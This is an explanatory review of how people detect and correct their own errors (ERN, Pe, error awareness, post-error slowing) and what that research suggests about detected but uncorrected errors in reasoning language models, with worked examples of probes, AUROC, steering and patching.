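# Detected but uncorrected errors in reasoning models, and what research on human error monitoring predicts

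## Error signals in people and in reasoning models

Error monitoring is the process by which people detect that they have just made a mistake. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have begun looking for something similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have focused especially on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

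Suppose a reasoning model is adding up two deliveries of bricks and writes "327 + 471 = 898" in its trace, when the right sum is 798. It carries the 898 into its next step and gives a wrong total with no sign of doubt. Yet a researcher who recorded the numbers inside the model as it ran can use them to tell, better than chance, which of its sums are wrong. Does that mean the model detected its error?

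### What "detected" can mean

Saying that a model detected an error can mean three things. The weakest is that the error was *decodable*, meaning that an outsider with the right tools can read it from the model's internal state, even if nothing in the model responds to it. A stronger claim is that the model *used* the information, meaning that some later computation depended on it, so removing or altering it would change what the model writes next. The claim can also be that the model *reported* the error in its text, either unprompted or when asked. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a model could write "let me check that" as a stock phrase, with no internal trace of a mistake.

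Research on people has the same three senses, mostly under other names. *Classifying Response Correctness across Different Task Sets* (2016) used machine learning to classify responses as right or wrong from recordings of brain activity, so those errors were decodable. On use, Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, note that error signals in the brain often, but not always, accompany a change in behaviour, such as slowing down on the next trial. Reporting is what psychologists call error awareness, a person's ability to say or show by a key press that they have just made a mistake. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, point out that all studies of error awareness ask people to signal their own mistakes, because only that judgement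 separates aware from unaware errors.

Detecting an error is also different from fixing it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind list of the abilities that a generally intelligent system should have. It puts "error monitoring" and "error correction" under separate headings. Noticing an error is part of monitoring, which is registering how well one is doing, while fixing it is part of control, which is changing behaviour in response. Since either can happen without the other, there are four possible outcomes: an error can be both detected and corrected, only detected, only corrected, or neither.

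| Outcome | A person | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Detected and corrected | A typist notices a wrong letter and retypes it | The model marks its trivia answer wrong and replaces it with the right one |
| Detected, not corrected | Someone presses a button when the signal meant "don't press", and knows it, but it is too late to take the press back | The model marks its answer wrong and replaces it with another wrong one |
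| Corrected, not detected | Someone's eyes dart towards a flash they were meant to look away from, then swing to the correct side, and the person never notices | The model marks its wrong answer right, then gives the right one when asked again |
| Neither | Someone forgets that a repeated number needs a special button, presses the usual one and rates the response correct | The model marks its wrong answer right and then repeats it |

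*Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020) describes the tasks behind the eye-movement, button and repeated-number cases. The model's side of the table follows an experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, answered about 7,200 trivia questions. After each answer, it judged whether the answer was correct, then answered the question again. It accepted 68% of its wrong answers and flagged the other 32%. It then changed 97% of the errors it had flagged and 27% of those it had accepted. Between 28% and 40% of the changed answers were correct, whether or not the model had flagged the original.

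Multiplying those rates gives a rough count for each outcome. Of every 100 wrong answers, the model flagged and corrected about 10, flagged about 22 without reaching the right answer, corrected about 6 that it had accepted, and neither flagged nor corrected the remaining 62. A changed answer can still be wrong. These counts treat an error as detected only if the model reported it when asked, and they come from a model that wrote no reasoning trace. If "detected" meant "decodable", many of the 62 might count as detected but uncorrected, and whether they should is a large part of the dispute.

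### The flanker task and the brain's response to a mistake

To study errors, psychologists need a simple task on which people make many mistakes through slips rather than ignorance. One such task is the flanker task, which Barbara and Charles Eriksen published in 1974 using rows of letters. Many later versions use arrows. The participant sees a row such as → → ← → → and presses a button for the direction of the middle arrow, here left. The arrows on either side, called flankers, point the other way and make people more likely to press the wrong button.

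*Cognitive Electrophysiology in Socioeconomic Context in Adulthood* (2025) uses a typical flanker task. Five arrowheads appear for 200 milliseconds, and on half the trials the outer four point the opposite way from the central one. Each person does 400 trials in ten blocks. People see a message to respond faster if their error rate in a block falls below 10%, or more accurately if it rises above 20%. At an error rate of 15%, each person makes about 60 mistakes that can be analysed.

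Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage from electrodes on the scalp throughout the task. Unrelated activity obscures the response to an error on any single trial, so researchers average over many trials. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, took the stretch of recording from 200 milliseconds before each key press to 600 milliseconds after it. They subtracted the average voltage over the last 100 milliseconds before the press, so that every stretch started from the same level. They then aligned the stretches to the press and averaged them, separately for each person and each kind of response. Averaging preserves activity that occurs at the same moment after every error. Activity with no fixed timing relative to the press largely cancels, because it is positive on some trials and negative on others. With *n*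 trials it shrinks by a factor of about √*n*, so averaging 60 errors reduces it nearly eightfold.

Comparing the average EEG after errors with the average after correct responses shows two main waves. The first is the error-related negativity (ERN), a sharp negative wave that peaks about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the wrong response and is largest over the front and centre of the scalp. The second is the error positivity (Pe), a slower positive wave further back on the head, between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the error. Dumsky and colleagues measured the ERN as the mean voltage from 0 to 100 milliseconds at five electrodes near the front and centre, and the Pe as the mean from 200 to 500 milliseconds at five electrodes towards the back. The early difference can be large. In *Classifying Response Correctness across Different Task Sets*, the voltage at one front-central electrode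 was about 10 microvolts more negative after errors than after correct responses, and the later positive difference was about 4 microvolts.

Michael Falkenstein's group in Dortmund and William Gehring's at the University of Michigan independently found the ERN around 1990. Falkenstein's group called it the error negativity. The Russian neuroscientist Natalia Bekhtereva had described an "error detector" in the brain as early as 1968. The wave comes from the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Fu and colleagues report that single neurons there change their firing about 100 milliseconds after a wrong action, before any outside feedback arrives.

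Researchers still disagree about what the ERN represents. It may reflect a mismatch between the actual response and the correct one, a conflict between two competing responses, or events going worse than expected. Dumsky and colleagues argue that all three accounts require the brain to represent the correct response in some form and compare it with the actual one. The Pe is more closely linked to awareness of the error than the ERN is, and the strength of the ERN's link is disputed.

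### Hidden states and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and it writes them one at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model in which each digit is its own token. If that model wrote the sum about bricks, it would go wrong when it wrote "8" instead of "7".

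To compute those probabilities from the text, the model passes every token through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B). At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Each layer adds to these numbers, drawing partly on the hidden states of earlier tokens but never on those of later ones. The numbers are unlabelled, and information such as "this sum is wrong", if present at all, is usually spread over many of them.

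A probe is a small classifier that tries to find it. To train one, researchers let the model do many sums, save the hidden state from each, and mark each sum right or wrong by checking the arithmetic. Sun and colleagues used 800 additions, half of them wrong, and kept 30% back for testing. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability:

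p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For example, a toy hidden state might consist of three numbers, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the probe might have weights (1.0, 0.4, 0.8) and *b* = −0.7. The products are 0.5, −0.4 and 1.6, which add up to 1.7. Adding *b* gives 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73, so the probe's estimated chance of an error is 73%. Training adjusts the weights and *b* until the probabilities are as close as possible to the marks that the researchers supplied. It does not change the language model.

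One of the error detectors that Sun and colleagues built looks similar to the comparison in theories of the ERN. It has two probes, one trained to read the digit the model is about to write and the other to read the correct digit, and it predicts an error when they disagree. But the researchers' program makes this comparison, whereas in a person the brain does, and the model may never make a similar one.

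Which token the hidden state comes from also matters. Sun and colleagues read it at the equals sign, before the model has written any of the sum, so their probes predict mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues read it at the line break right after the finished answer, where a signal could be a response to the mistake, as the ERN is.

### Counting an AUROC

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong case a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

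Say a probe scores seven sums. The four correct sums get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three wrong ones get the scores below.

| Score of the wrong sum | Correct sums with a lower score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 4 |

Pairing each of the three wrong sums with each of the four correct ones gives 12 pairs. The wrong sum has the higher score in 9 of them, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A tie would count as half. The AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the cases, and anyone who wants to act on the scores must still choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, this probe would catch two of the three errors and raise one false alarm, while a cut-off of 0.25 would catch all three but raise two false alarms.

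### Testing causes with steering and patching

Even a probe with a very high AUROC shows only that an error is decodable. Researchers have to interfere with the decoded information and see what changes to find out whether the model uses it.

In steering, researchers add a direction *v* to the hidden state *h* while the model is running, so that it becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push. The direction might be the probe's weights, or the average hidden state on wrong sums minus the average on right ones. If pushing towards "wrong" makes the model recheck its work more often, and an equally strong push in a random direction does not, then that direction has some influence on rechecking. A strong push can take the model into states it would never reach by itself, which makes some steering results hard to interpret.

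In patching, researchers run the model twice on inputs that differ in one respect, copy the hidden state at a chosen layer and token from one run into the other, and check whether the behaviour changes to match the run the state came from. The inserted state is one the model actually produced, rather than an artificial change. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer, so that the model lost much of its ability to flag mistakes, and then copied in the hidden state from the line break after the answer to see whether that ability returned. Neuroscientists have no equally precise method for people and rely on brain lesions and electrical stimulation, which affect whole regions at once.

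### Three views of uncorrected errors

Researchers can interpret the evidence on models in at least three ways. One view is that models detect many of their errors but don't act on them. The wrong sum about bricks, for example, would produce an internal error signal that doesn't affect what the model writes next. Another view is that internal error signals do drive correction, and errors survive when the signal is too weak or the model has no better answer. A third is that models never detected most of the errors they leave uncorrected, and probes succeed on those cases by picking up something else, such as the question's difficulty.

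## How brain signals of error come apart from awareness of error

People notice nearly all their mistakes in ordinary button-pressing tasks. *Error awareness and the insula* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) puts the figure at 90% or more for the flanker task. For about a decade after the ERN was discovered, researchers had so few unnoticed errors to study that it was hard to tell whether the wave depends on noticing the error. If it doesn't, the human brain can register an error that the person cannot report, which would be the nearest precedent for a model that detects a mistake and continues without correcting it.

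To study how brain signals of error differ from awareness of error, researchers need tasks in which people make many errors without noticing. These tasks have involved stimuli that are hard to see, reflexive eye movements, or sets of rules that are hard to keep in mind together. The findings have depended partly on the task.

### An ERN without awareness

*Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, 2001) tested 12 female students on an eye-movement task. A cue appeared suddenly in one of four places, and the student had to look to the opposite side. Sudden cues attract the eyes automatically, so people often glance at them first. One second after the cue, a cross appeared in the correct place, and the student pressed a button only if she thought her eyes had gone towards the cue.

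In an earlier experiment by Mokler and Fischer, participants glanced the wrong way on 19% of trials and almost always corrected their gaze at once, but they noticed only half of these errors. One explanation is that regions below the cortex produce most of the reflexive glance. The brain also plans a deliberate eye movement by its endpoint, which is the same whether the eyes start from the centre or from the wrong side, so people probably don't notice the longer corrective movement.

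Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found a sizeable ERN after wrong eye movements whether or not participants noticed them, but the Pe was much larger after errors they noticed. They concluded that the two waves reflect separate monitoring processes, and that only the later one, the Pe, is associated with conscious recognition of the error. Two earlier findings were consistent with this. When people's muscles began to press the wrong button but they stopped and pressed the right one instead, they showed an ERN but no Pe. In highly hypnotisable people, hypnosis nearly eliminated the Pe but left the ERN unchanged.

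Twelve people is a small sample for showing that something makes no difference. With that many, a within-person comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times its standard deviation across people. But other groups got the same result. Kirschner and colleagues list seven studies, including this one, that found no relationship between the ERN and awareness, and four that found one.

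Several of the seven studies used go/no-go tasks, in which people press a button for most stimuli and must hold back for a few. In *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people such a task. They saw a stream of colour words and were told to press for each one unless it repeated the previous word or its ink didn't match its meaning. After each press, they rated it as correct or wrong. They pressed on about half of the trials where they should have held back, and noticed 81% of those errors.

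The ERN averaged −1.32 microvolts on noticed errors, −1.09 on unnoticed errors and 0.24 on correct presses. The difference between noticed and unnoticed errors was well within chance. The Pe differed widely between the two, at 3.83 microvolts on noticed errors and −0.72 on unnoticed ones.

Wang and colleagues then looked only at theta activity, the part of the EEG that repeats four to eight times a second and contributes much of the ERN. Theta power rose by about 17% on noticed errors and 6% on unnoticed ones. The ERN measured from theta alone was also larger on noticed errors (−1.18 against −0.70 microvolts). They argue that early monitoring contributes to awareness, and that faster brain activity hides this in ordinary averages. The power difference was large and consistent, but its timing is uncertain. A single theta cycle lasts 125 to 250 milliseconds, and their measurement window began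 150 milliseconds before the press, so some of the difference may have arisen before the error or belong to the start of the Pe.

### An ERN that shrinks on unnoticed errors

The oldest evidence that the ERN does track awareness comes from a flanker task with dim letters that Scheffers and Coles ran in 2000. Participants pressed one key for H and another for S, then rated their accuracy on a five-point scale from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct". According to Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, the ERN matched participants' ratings rather than their actual accuracy. It was large when people had pressed the correct key but felt sure they were wrong, and small when they had pressed the wrong key but felt sure they were right.

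Nieuwenhuis and colleagues did not find this surprising. Someone who misreads a dim S as an H and presses the H key has done what they meant to do, so the brain has no mismatch to detect. A fair test requires errors that people miss even though their brains have the correct response available. The researchers chose the eye-movement task for that reason.

The same task later gave the opposite result. In *Error Awareness Revisited*, Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2011) ran a version of it with 17 people and 424 trials each, and asked participants after every trial whether they had made a mistake. Participants made errors they noticed on 14% of trials and errors they missed on 8.5%. The ERN was larger on the noticed errors. It was again larger in a second experiment with a different layout and timing, and participants rated their accuracy faster on trials with a larger ERN. Asking after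 every trial avoids treating a missing button press as a lack of awareness, but that doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, because Endrass, Reuter and Kathmann (2007) also asked after every trial and found no difference in the ERN.

In Kirschner and colleagues' number task, people missed 42% of their errors. Among the 32 participants with EEG recordings, the ERN was larger on noticed errors, but the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.057, or 0.036 after controlling for variation in stimulus timing). The Pe was also larger on noticed errors, and this difference was clearer (*p* = 0.006). Both waves were largest when people noticed the error and reported it quickly.

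If the true effect on the ERN is small, samples of this size should give mixed results. Brain imaging findings are consistent with this. In *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, Dali, Brosnan and colleagues (2022) scanned 402 people during a go/no-go task. The anterior cingulate cortex, the region most often named as the source of the ERN, was more active on noticed errors than on unnoticed ones. Members of the same team had earlier found no difference in samples of 13 and 16 people, but did find one in a sample of 27 and when they pooled all three samples. But their scanner took only one image every 2.46 seconds, so it could not separate the first tenth of a second after an error from what followed. The extra activity may therefore be a result of noticing the error.

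The likeliest reading is that unnoticed errors do produce an ERN, which in some tasks is smaller than the ERN on noticed ones.

### Error neurons

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and recordings from these electrodes give better timing. In the recordings that Fu and colleagues review, some of the neurons in the medial frontal cortex that respond to errors fire more after a wrong response than after a right one, and others fire less. Their activity is locked in time to the movement, so it cannot be purely a reaction to something the person saw or heard.

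The ERN also seems to travel from the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, to the middle cingulate cortex. When recorded directly from the brain, it peaks about 100 milliseconds after the error in the first region and about 130 milliseconds after it in the second. In sessions that covered both the cingulate and the neighbouring supplementary motor area, the cingulate ERN appeared only when an ERN had already appeared in the supplementary motor area. In both the pre-supplementary motor area and the cingulate, the size of this directly recorded ERN predicts how fast error neurons fire, but not how fast other nearby neurons fire. This is the best evidence so far that the ERN comes from cells that respond to errors.

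Fu and colleagues propose that these neurons can detect errors without awareness. They infer this from the scalp studies in which unnoticed errors produced an ERN, so their argument depends on how one interprets those studies.

### Awareness without an ERN

The reverse case, awareness with no ERN, needs an error that people can recognise without knowing what they should have done. Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser devised a flanker task in 2018 that produces such errors. In the version that Dumsky and colleagues used, a trial goes like this:

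1. Seven letters appear in a row, with a target in the middle and three identical flankers on each side. There are three keys, and each stands for two letters.
2. The flankers always belong to a different key from the target. Participants know this, so they know that pressing the flankers' key is always an error.
3. On two-thirds of trials a meaningless pattern, called a mask, replaces the target after 133 or 250 milliseconds, which leaves enough time to see it. On the other third, the mask is there from the start and no target ever appears.
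4. The participant presses a key with the left hand, and then uses the right hand to mark that press as correct, wrong or unsure.

Suppose the flankers are Ps and the target is missing. Someone who hurriedly presses the P key can tell that this was wrong, but doesn't know which of the other two keys would have been right. Di Gregorio and colleagues found a Pe but no ERN on such errors. They didn't ask participants about their errors, so they could not show that participants were aware of them.

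Dumsky and colleagues added the fourth step. They tested 33 people and based their main analysis on the 21 who reported more than 40% of their flanker errors when the target was missing. The wave amplitudes below are differences from correct responses, in microvolts.

| Response | Reported as wrong | ERN | Pe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flankers' key, target shown | 84% | −1.25 | 2.75 |
| Flankers' key, no target | 82% | −0.08 | 2.43 |
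| One of the other two keys, no target | 3% | −0.07 | 1.54 |

People reported these errors about as often without a target as with one, and the Pe was nearly as large, but the ERN almost disappeared. When there was no target and they pressed one of the other two keys, they had an even chance of being wrong. They marked 93% of those presses "unsure", and the Pe was smaller. One interpretation is that the Pe grows with the probability of an error.

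The result is weaker than it looks in the table. No response can be correct when there is no target, so the researchers compared the errors without a target to correct responses from trials with the 133-millisecond target. When compared to correct responses from the 250-millisecond trials instead, these errors showed a small but significant negativity of 0.55 microvolts, which Dumsky and colleagues attribute to a difference between the two sets of correct responses. The ERN for errors without a target was also not significantly smaller than the ERN with the 133-millisecond target, and the test of whether the two waves changed differently across conditions narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.054). So people can clearly be aware of an error without an ERN of the usual size, but it is less certain that the ERN was completely absent.

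The 12 people outside the main analysis rarely reported errors when there was no target, and their Pe on those errors was smaller. With a visible target they reported errors about as well as everyone else. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that, to notice errors, these people may rely more on the ERN, or on whatever produces it, and less on the rule about flankers than the others do.

Brain damage can also disrupt one process without eliminating the other. In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (2015), Maier and colleagues report that damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex impaired patients' fast response to errors, but they could still signal that they had made one.

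### Errors in inner speech

All of these errors are movements of the hand or eye. A reasoning model makes its mistakes in text, and the closest human case is a mistake in silent verbal thought. In earlier studies, people named pictures silently and pressed a button if the name contained a certain sound. Wrong presses produced an ERN, but *Detecting self-produced speech errors before and after articulation* points out that the error might have been in deciding whether to press rather than in the silent word.

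*The neural signature of an erroneous thought* (Steinhauser, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) examined errors made without movement. Participants did two versions of a decision task that differed only in how they answered, with a movement in one and in inner speech in the other. Nothing observable marks the moment of a silent answer, so the researchers aligned the EEG to the stimulus and used a statistical method to separate out the activity related to the response. Silent errors produced an ERN and then a Pe, as overt errors did, and theta activity was similar too. A classifier trained on theta activity from the movement version also worked on the silent version, which suggests that one monitoring system serves both.

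Nobody else can hear a silent answer, so the researchers had to rely on the participants' own judgements to find the errors. The data therefore included only silent errors that participants believed they had made. The experiment shows that error monitoring extends to thoughts, but it cannot show whether an unnoticed error in thought also produces an ERN. A single silent answer is also much simpler than a long chain of reasoning, in which a mistake may become apparent only several steps later.

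### Conflict, cancellation and accumulated evidence

Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2004 that the ERN reflects conflict between responses. On this account, as Dumsky explains in *Unraveling Early Error Processing*, the brain continues to process the stimulus after a hasty wrong press, and the correct response becomes active before the wrong one has faded. For example, the wrong response might have an activation of 0.9 at the moment of the press, and the correct one 0.1. A moment later they might be at 0.7 and 0.6. If conflict is the product of the two, it has risen from 0.09 to 0.42. After a correct press, further processing only strengthens the response already chosen, so little conflict follows.

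This explains much of the evidence. A dim letter activates the correct response only weakly, so the ERN is small and the person is less likely to notice the error. ERN size and awareness would then be correlated without either causing the other. When there is no target, the brain has no correct response to activate. On go/no-go errors, the correct response was to do nothing, and Wang and colleagues suggest that conflict is therefore weak whether or not people notice the error.

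Yeung and colleagues also suggested that people become aware of an error when enough conflict has built up. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* compares this account with a rival one, in which people detect the late correct response itself, as a kind of internal correction. Neither account easily explains the errors Dumsky and colleagues studied, where people knew they were wrong but had no correct response available. Conflict or correction may often lead to awareness, but people must also be able to become aware of errors in some other way.

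*Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (Pfister, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that the ERN reflects the cancelling of a wrong action, which would make it a sign of control as much as of monitoring. People hold down a wrong key for less time than a right one, as if they had begun to take the press back, and the size and timing of the ERN varied with how long they held it. An ERN on an unnoticed error would then mean that the brain had already started to respond to the mistake.

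According to the leading account, which Steinhauser and Yeung proposed in 2010, the Pe reflects evidence of an error building up over time. A person reports an error when the total passes a criterion, the amount of evidence they require before calling a response wrong. Suppose five errors produce 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of evidence. A person with a criterion of 2.5 reports three of them. Given the same evidence, a more cautious person with a criterion of 3.5 reports only two. The error with 3 units is "aware" for the first person and "unaware" for the second, so an error can go unreported even when there is considerable evidence of it.

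Recordings fit this idea well. Klein and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which people pressed a second button as soon as they realised they had made a mistake. The Pe was more closely tied to the second press than to the error, and it predicted that press in advance. In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, the signal built up faster when people reported the error sooner, and it reached its threshold around the time of the report. In *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021) argue from such findings that the Pe is the accumulation process itself.

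Wessel and colleagues suggest that people's evidence of an error can come from the ERN, what they see, what they feel from their muscles, and other changes in the body. In their experiments, people's hearts slowed only after errors they noticed, and their pupils widened more after those errors than after unnoticed ones. These changes could help people notice an error, but they could just as easily result from noticing it.

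### Why a first-order system cannot judge its own best choice wrong

A person can pick the answer that seems best and decide moments later that it was wrong. To explain this, Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, distinguish first-order confidence, which comes from the same signal used to choose the answer, from second-order confidence, which comes from a partly separate evaluation of that choice.

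A small example shows the limit of a first-order system. Suppose a faint arrow points left or right with equal probability. The system receives a signal *x*, which averages +1 when the arrow points right and −1 when it points left, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the arrow points right is then

p(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)

If *x* is 0.3, this comes to 65%, so the system answers "right" with 65% confidence. If *x* is −0.3, it answers "left" with the same confidence. Because it always picks whichever option is above 50%, it can be unsure of its answer but can never rate that answer as probably wrong.

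The limit is looser with more than two options. If the best of ten answers has a probability of only 20%, a first-order system could correctly judge it more likely wrong than right. But the system would have no better answer to switch to, because none of the others is more probable.

The system can still detect an error in several ways. It may receive more evidence after the choice. If a second, independent signal of −0.8 arrives, the two signals add up to −0.5 and the probability of "right" falls to 27%, so the system can reject its answer without a separate evaluator. This is similar to the conflict theory, in which the brain continues to process the stimulus after the press. The error may also be a slip of the hand. If the signal favoured "left" but the finger pressed "right", a system that knows which key it pressed can detect the mismatch.

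Fleming and Daw's solution is to let the evaluation draw on a signal of its own, and to treat the choice as if someone else had made it. Suppose the chooser answered "right", while the evaluator's own signal *y* is −1.5, with separate noise of the same size. On that signal alone, the probability of "right" is 5%. But the choice is evidence too, because a chooser with this much noise is correct 84% of the time. Combining the two, by multiplying the odds, gives

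odds of "right" = (0.84 / 0.16) × e⁻³ ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 21%. The evaluator concludes that the choice was probably wrong. This works only because *y* contains something that *x* did not. If the two signals were always identical, the evaluator would learn nothing new and its confidence could not fall below 50%.

People's errors in Dumsky and colleagues' task have this structure. They hastily pressed the key that the flankers indicated, then judged their response using the rule that the flankers' key is always wrong, which they had failed to take into account when they pressed it.

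### What a missing report shows

Researchers agree that the Pe correlates more closely with awareness than the ERN does, and most accept that errors people don't report can produce an ERN. They still disagree about what the ERN reflects and whether it contributes to awareness.

Both disputes depend on using people's reports to sort errors into "aware" and "unaware". Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledged that someone might be briefly aware of an error but no longer have it in mind by the time they answer. In experiments like theirs, where people press a button only to report an error, a person who is unsure or too slow is also counted as unaware.

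Misclassifying a few errors can change the result. Suppose noticed errors produce an ERN of −4 microvolts and unnoticed ones produce none. If a quarter of the errors in the "unaware" group were really noticed, that group would average −1 microvolt, which would look like an ERN without awareness. If unnoticed errors really produced −2 microvolts, the same mixing would shrink the difference between the groups from 2 microvolts to 1.5, and a small study would be more likely to miss it. Unnoticed errors can also be counted as noticed. Dali and colleagues treated any departure from the usual pattern of presses after an error as a sign of awareness, which may have included some lapses of attention.

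Researchers can't yet use brain signals in place of people's own reports of whether they noticed an error. They know that the Pe is related to awareness only because it matches what people say, so they can't easily use it to show that someone was wrong about their own awareness. The Pe is also too noisy to show whether someone noticed a particular error. When Kirschner and colleagues trained a classifier on the EEG after each error to predict whether the person would report it, the classifier was right at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

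## What people do after an error, and what that predicts for models

People who don't report an error may still fix it, respond more slowly on the next trial, or feel less sure of their answer. These reactions suggest that the brain used information about the error, whereas a brain wave alone shows only that researchers can decode that information.

### Correction without feedback

In 1966 Patrick Rabbitt showed that people doing a fast button-pressing task could correct most of their mistakes without being told they had made them. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews his experiments and the work that followed. Corrections were faster than ordinary correct responses. In a later experiment by Marco-Pallarés and colleagues, correct responses took an average of 382 milliseconds, while corrections came 179 milliseconds after the wrong press. Muscles start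 to contract at least 70 milliseconds before a finger completes a press, so people had begun to correct themselves by about 110 milliseconds after the error, just after the ERN peaks.

Rabbitt compared a decision to votes arriving from a committee. A hasty decision may follow the first few votes, and later votes then reveal the mistake. *Metacognition in human decision-making* reports that people are worse at detecting their errors when the stimulus appears only briefly or when the next one follows quickly. This suggests that detection depends on continuing to process the stimulus after the response. *What is left after an error* reports that skilled typists can find and correct errors with their hands covered and the text hidden.

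Detecting an error quickly doesn't help if there is no way to act on it. Vidal and colleagues describe a French railway accident in 1985, when a traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line while another was coming the other way. The controller realised the mistake almost immediately but had no radio link to the driver, and 35 people died.

People also correct errors without reporting them. The earlier evidence came from eye movements, which are simple and partly reflexive. Correcting a typing error takes more steps, because the typist has to stop, delete the wrong letter, type the right one and resume in the right place. For *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected 14,841 typing errors from 136 people. Participants heard a word of seven or eight letters, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then said whether they had made an error. The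 instructions stressed that a corrected error still counted.

In the first of two studies, people used the backspace key on 900 of the trials with errors, and on 173 of these (19%) they said they had made no error. To rule out misunderstandings and wrong key presses, the second study had participants type out "yes" or "no". It also asked anyone who had used the backspace but denied making an error whether they had tried to correct anything. Participants denied an error on 394 of 3,817 trials with a backspace (10%), and on 241 of those 394 they also denied trying to correct one.

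People who don't report a correction might have noticed it and forgotten it a second later. Pinet and Nozari argue that unreported corrections would then be most common in the middle of a word, because people usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best. Instead, they were slightly more common at the beginning and end. But this argument assumes that people forget corrections the way they forget items in a list.

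Some of the denials are probably unreliable answers, since people also claimed to have tried to correct 825 errors on which they never pressed backspace. But careless answering doesn't easily explain why, when correcting a letter immediately, people both pressed backspace and typed the replacement letter faster in corrections they didn't report than in ones they did. The keystrokes before and after the correction showed no reliable difference.

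People also failed to report 23% of the corrections that produced the right word, compared with 11% of those that didn't. Pinet and Nozari suggest that the typing system replaces a wrong letter with the next most active one. If there is only one strong candidate, the replacement is usually right and is finished before the typist notices. If there are several, choosing between them takes longer, which makes the typist more likely to notice, and the choice is less likely to be right.

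### Slowing down after an error

Rabbitt also discovered post-error slowing, the tendency to respond more slowly on the trial after an error. The effect can be very small. In Kirschner and colleagues' number task, people were only 11.5 milliseconds slower after errors they had noticed, and they did not slow down reliably after errors they had missed. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two kinds of error, so the result does not establish that slowing requires awareness. Four earlier studies found more slowing after noticed errors, but others found no slowing or even that people sped up.

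Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure slowing. They usually compare trials after errors with trials after correct responses, and *How to measure post-error slowing* (2012) shows that gradual changes in performance can distort this comparison. Suppose someone takes 400 milliseconds per trial and makes 5 errors in the first 100 trials, then tires and takes 500 milliseconds per trial, making 15 errors in the next 100. Most errors come from the slow half, so trials after errors average 475 milliseconds, while trials after correct responses average 447. The person appears to slow down by 28 milliseconds after errors, even though errors had no effect on their speed. Comparing the trial after each error with the one just before it largely avoids this problem.

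Dutilh and colleagues tested five explanations of the slowing in *Testing theories of post-error slowing* (2012). People might become more cautious after an error, be distracted by it, waste time on something irrelevant, become biased against the response they just made, or become more variable in their biases. The researchers used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. In a simple version, the thresholds are at +*a* and −*a*, evidence drifts towards the correct one at an average rate *v*, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. Then

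accuracy = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᵃᵛ) and mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

Caution raises the threshold *a*, while distraction lowers the drift rate *v*. Both make people slower, but they have opposite effects on accuracy:

| State | *a* | *v* | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| More cautious | 1.2 | 1 | 92% | 1.00 |
| Distracted | 1 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.86 |

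*Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (Ritz, Leng and Shenhav, 2021) cites Dutilh and colleagues' results as evidence that a higher threshold can explain why responses after errors are both slower and more accurate. But accuracy often doesn't improve after an error, and it sometimes falls. Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009) proposed that people slow down because errors are rare, and rare events draw attention away from the task. When they made errors more common than correct responses, people slowed down after correct responses, which extra caution after mistakes cannot explain.

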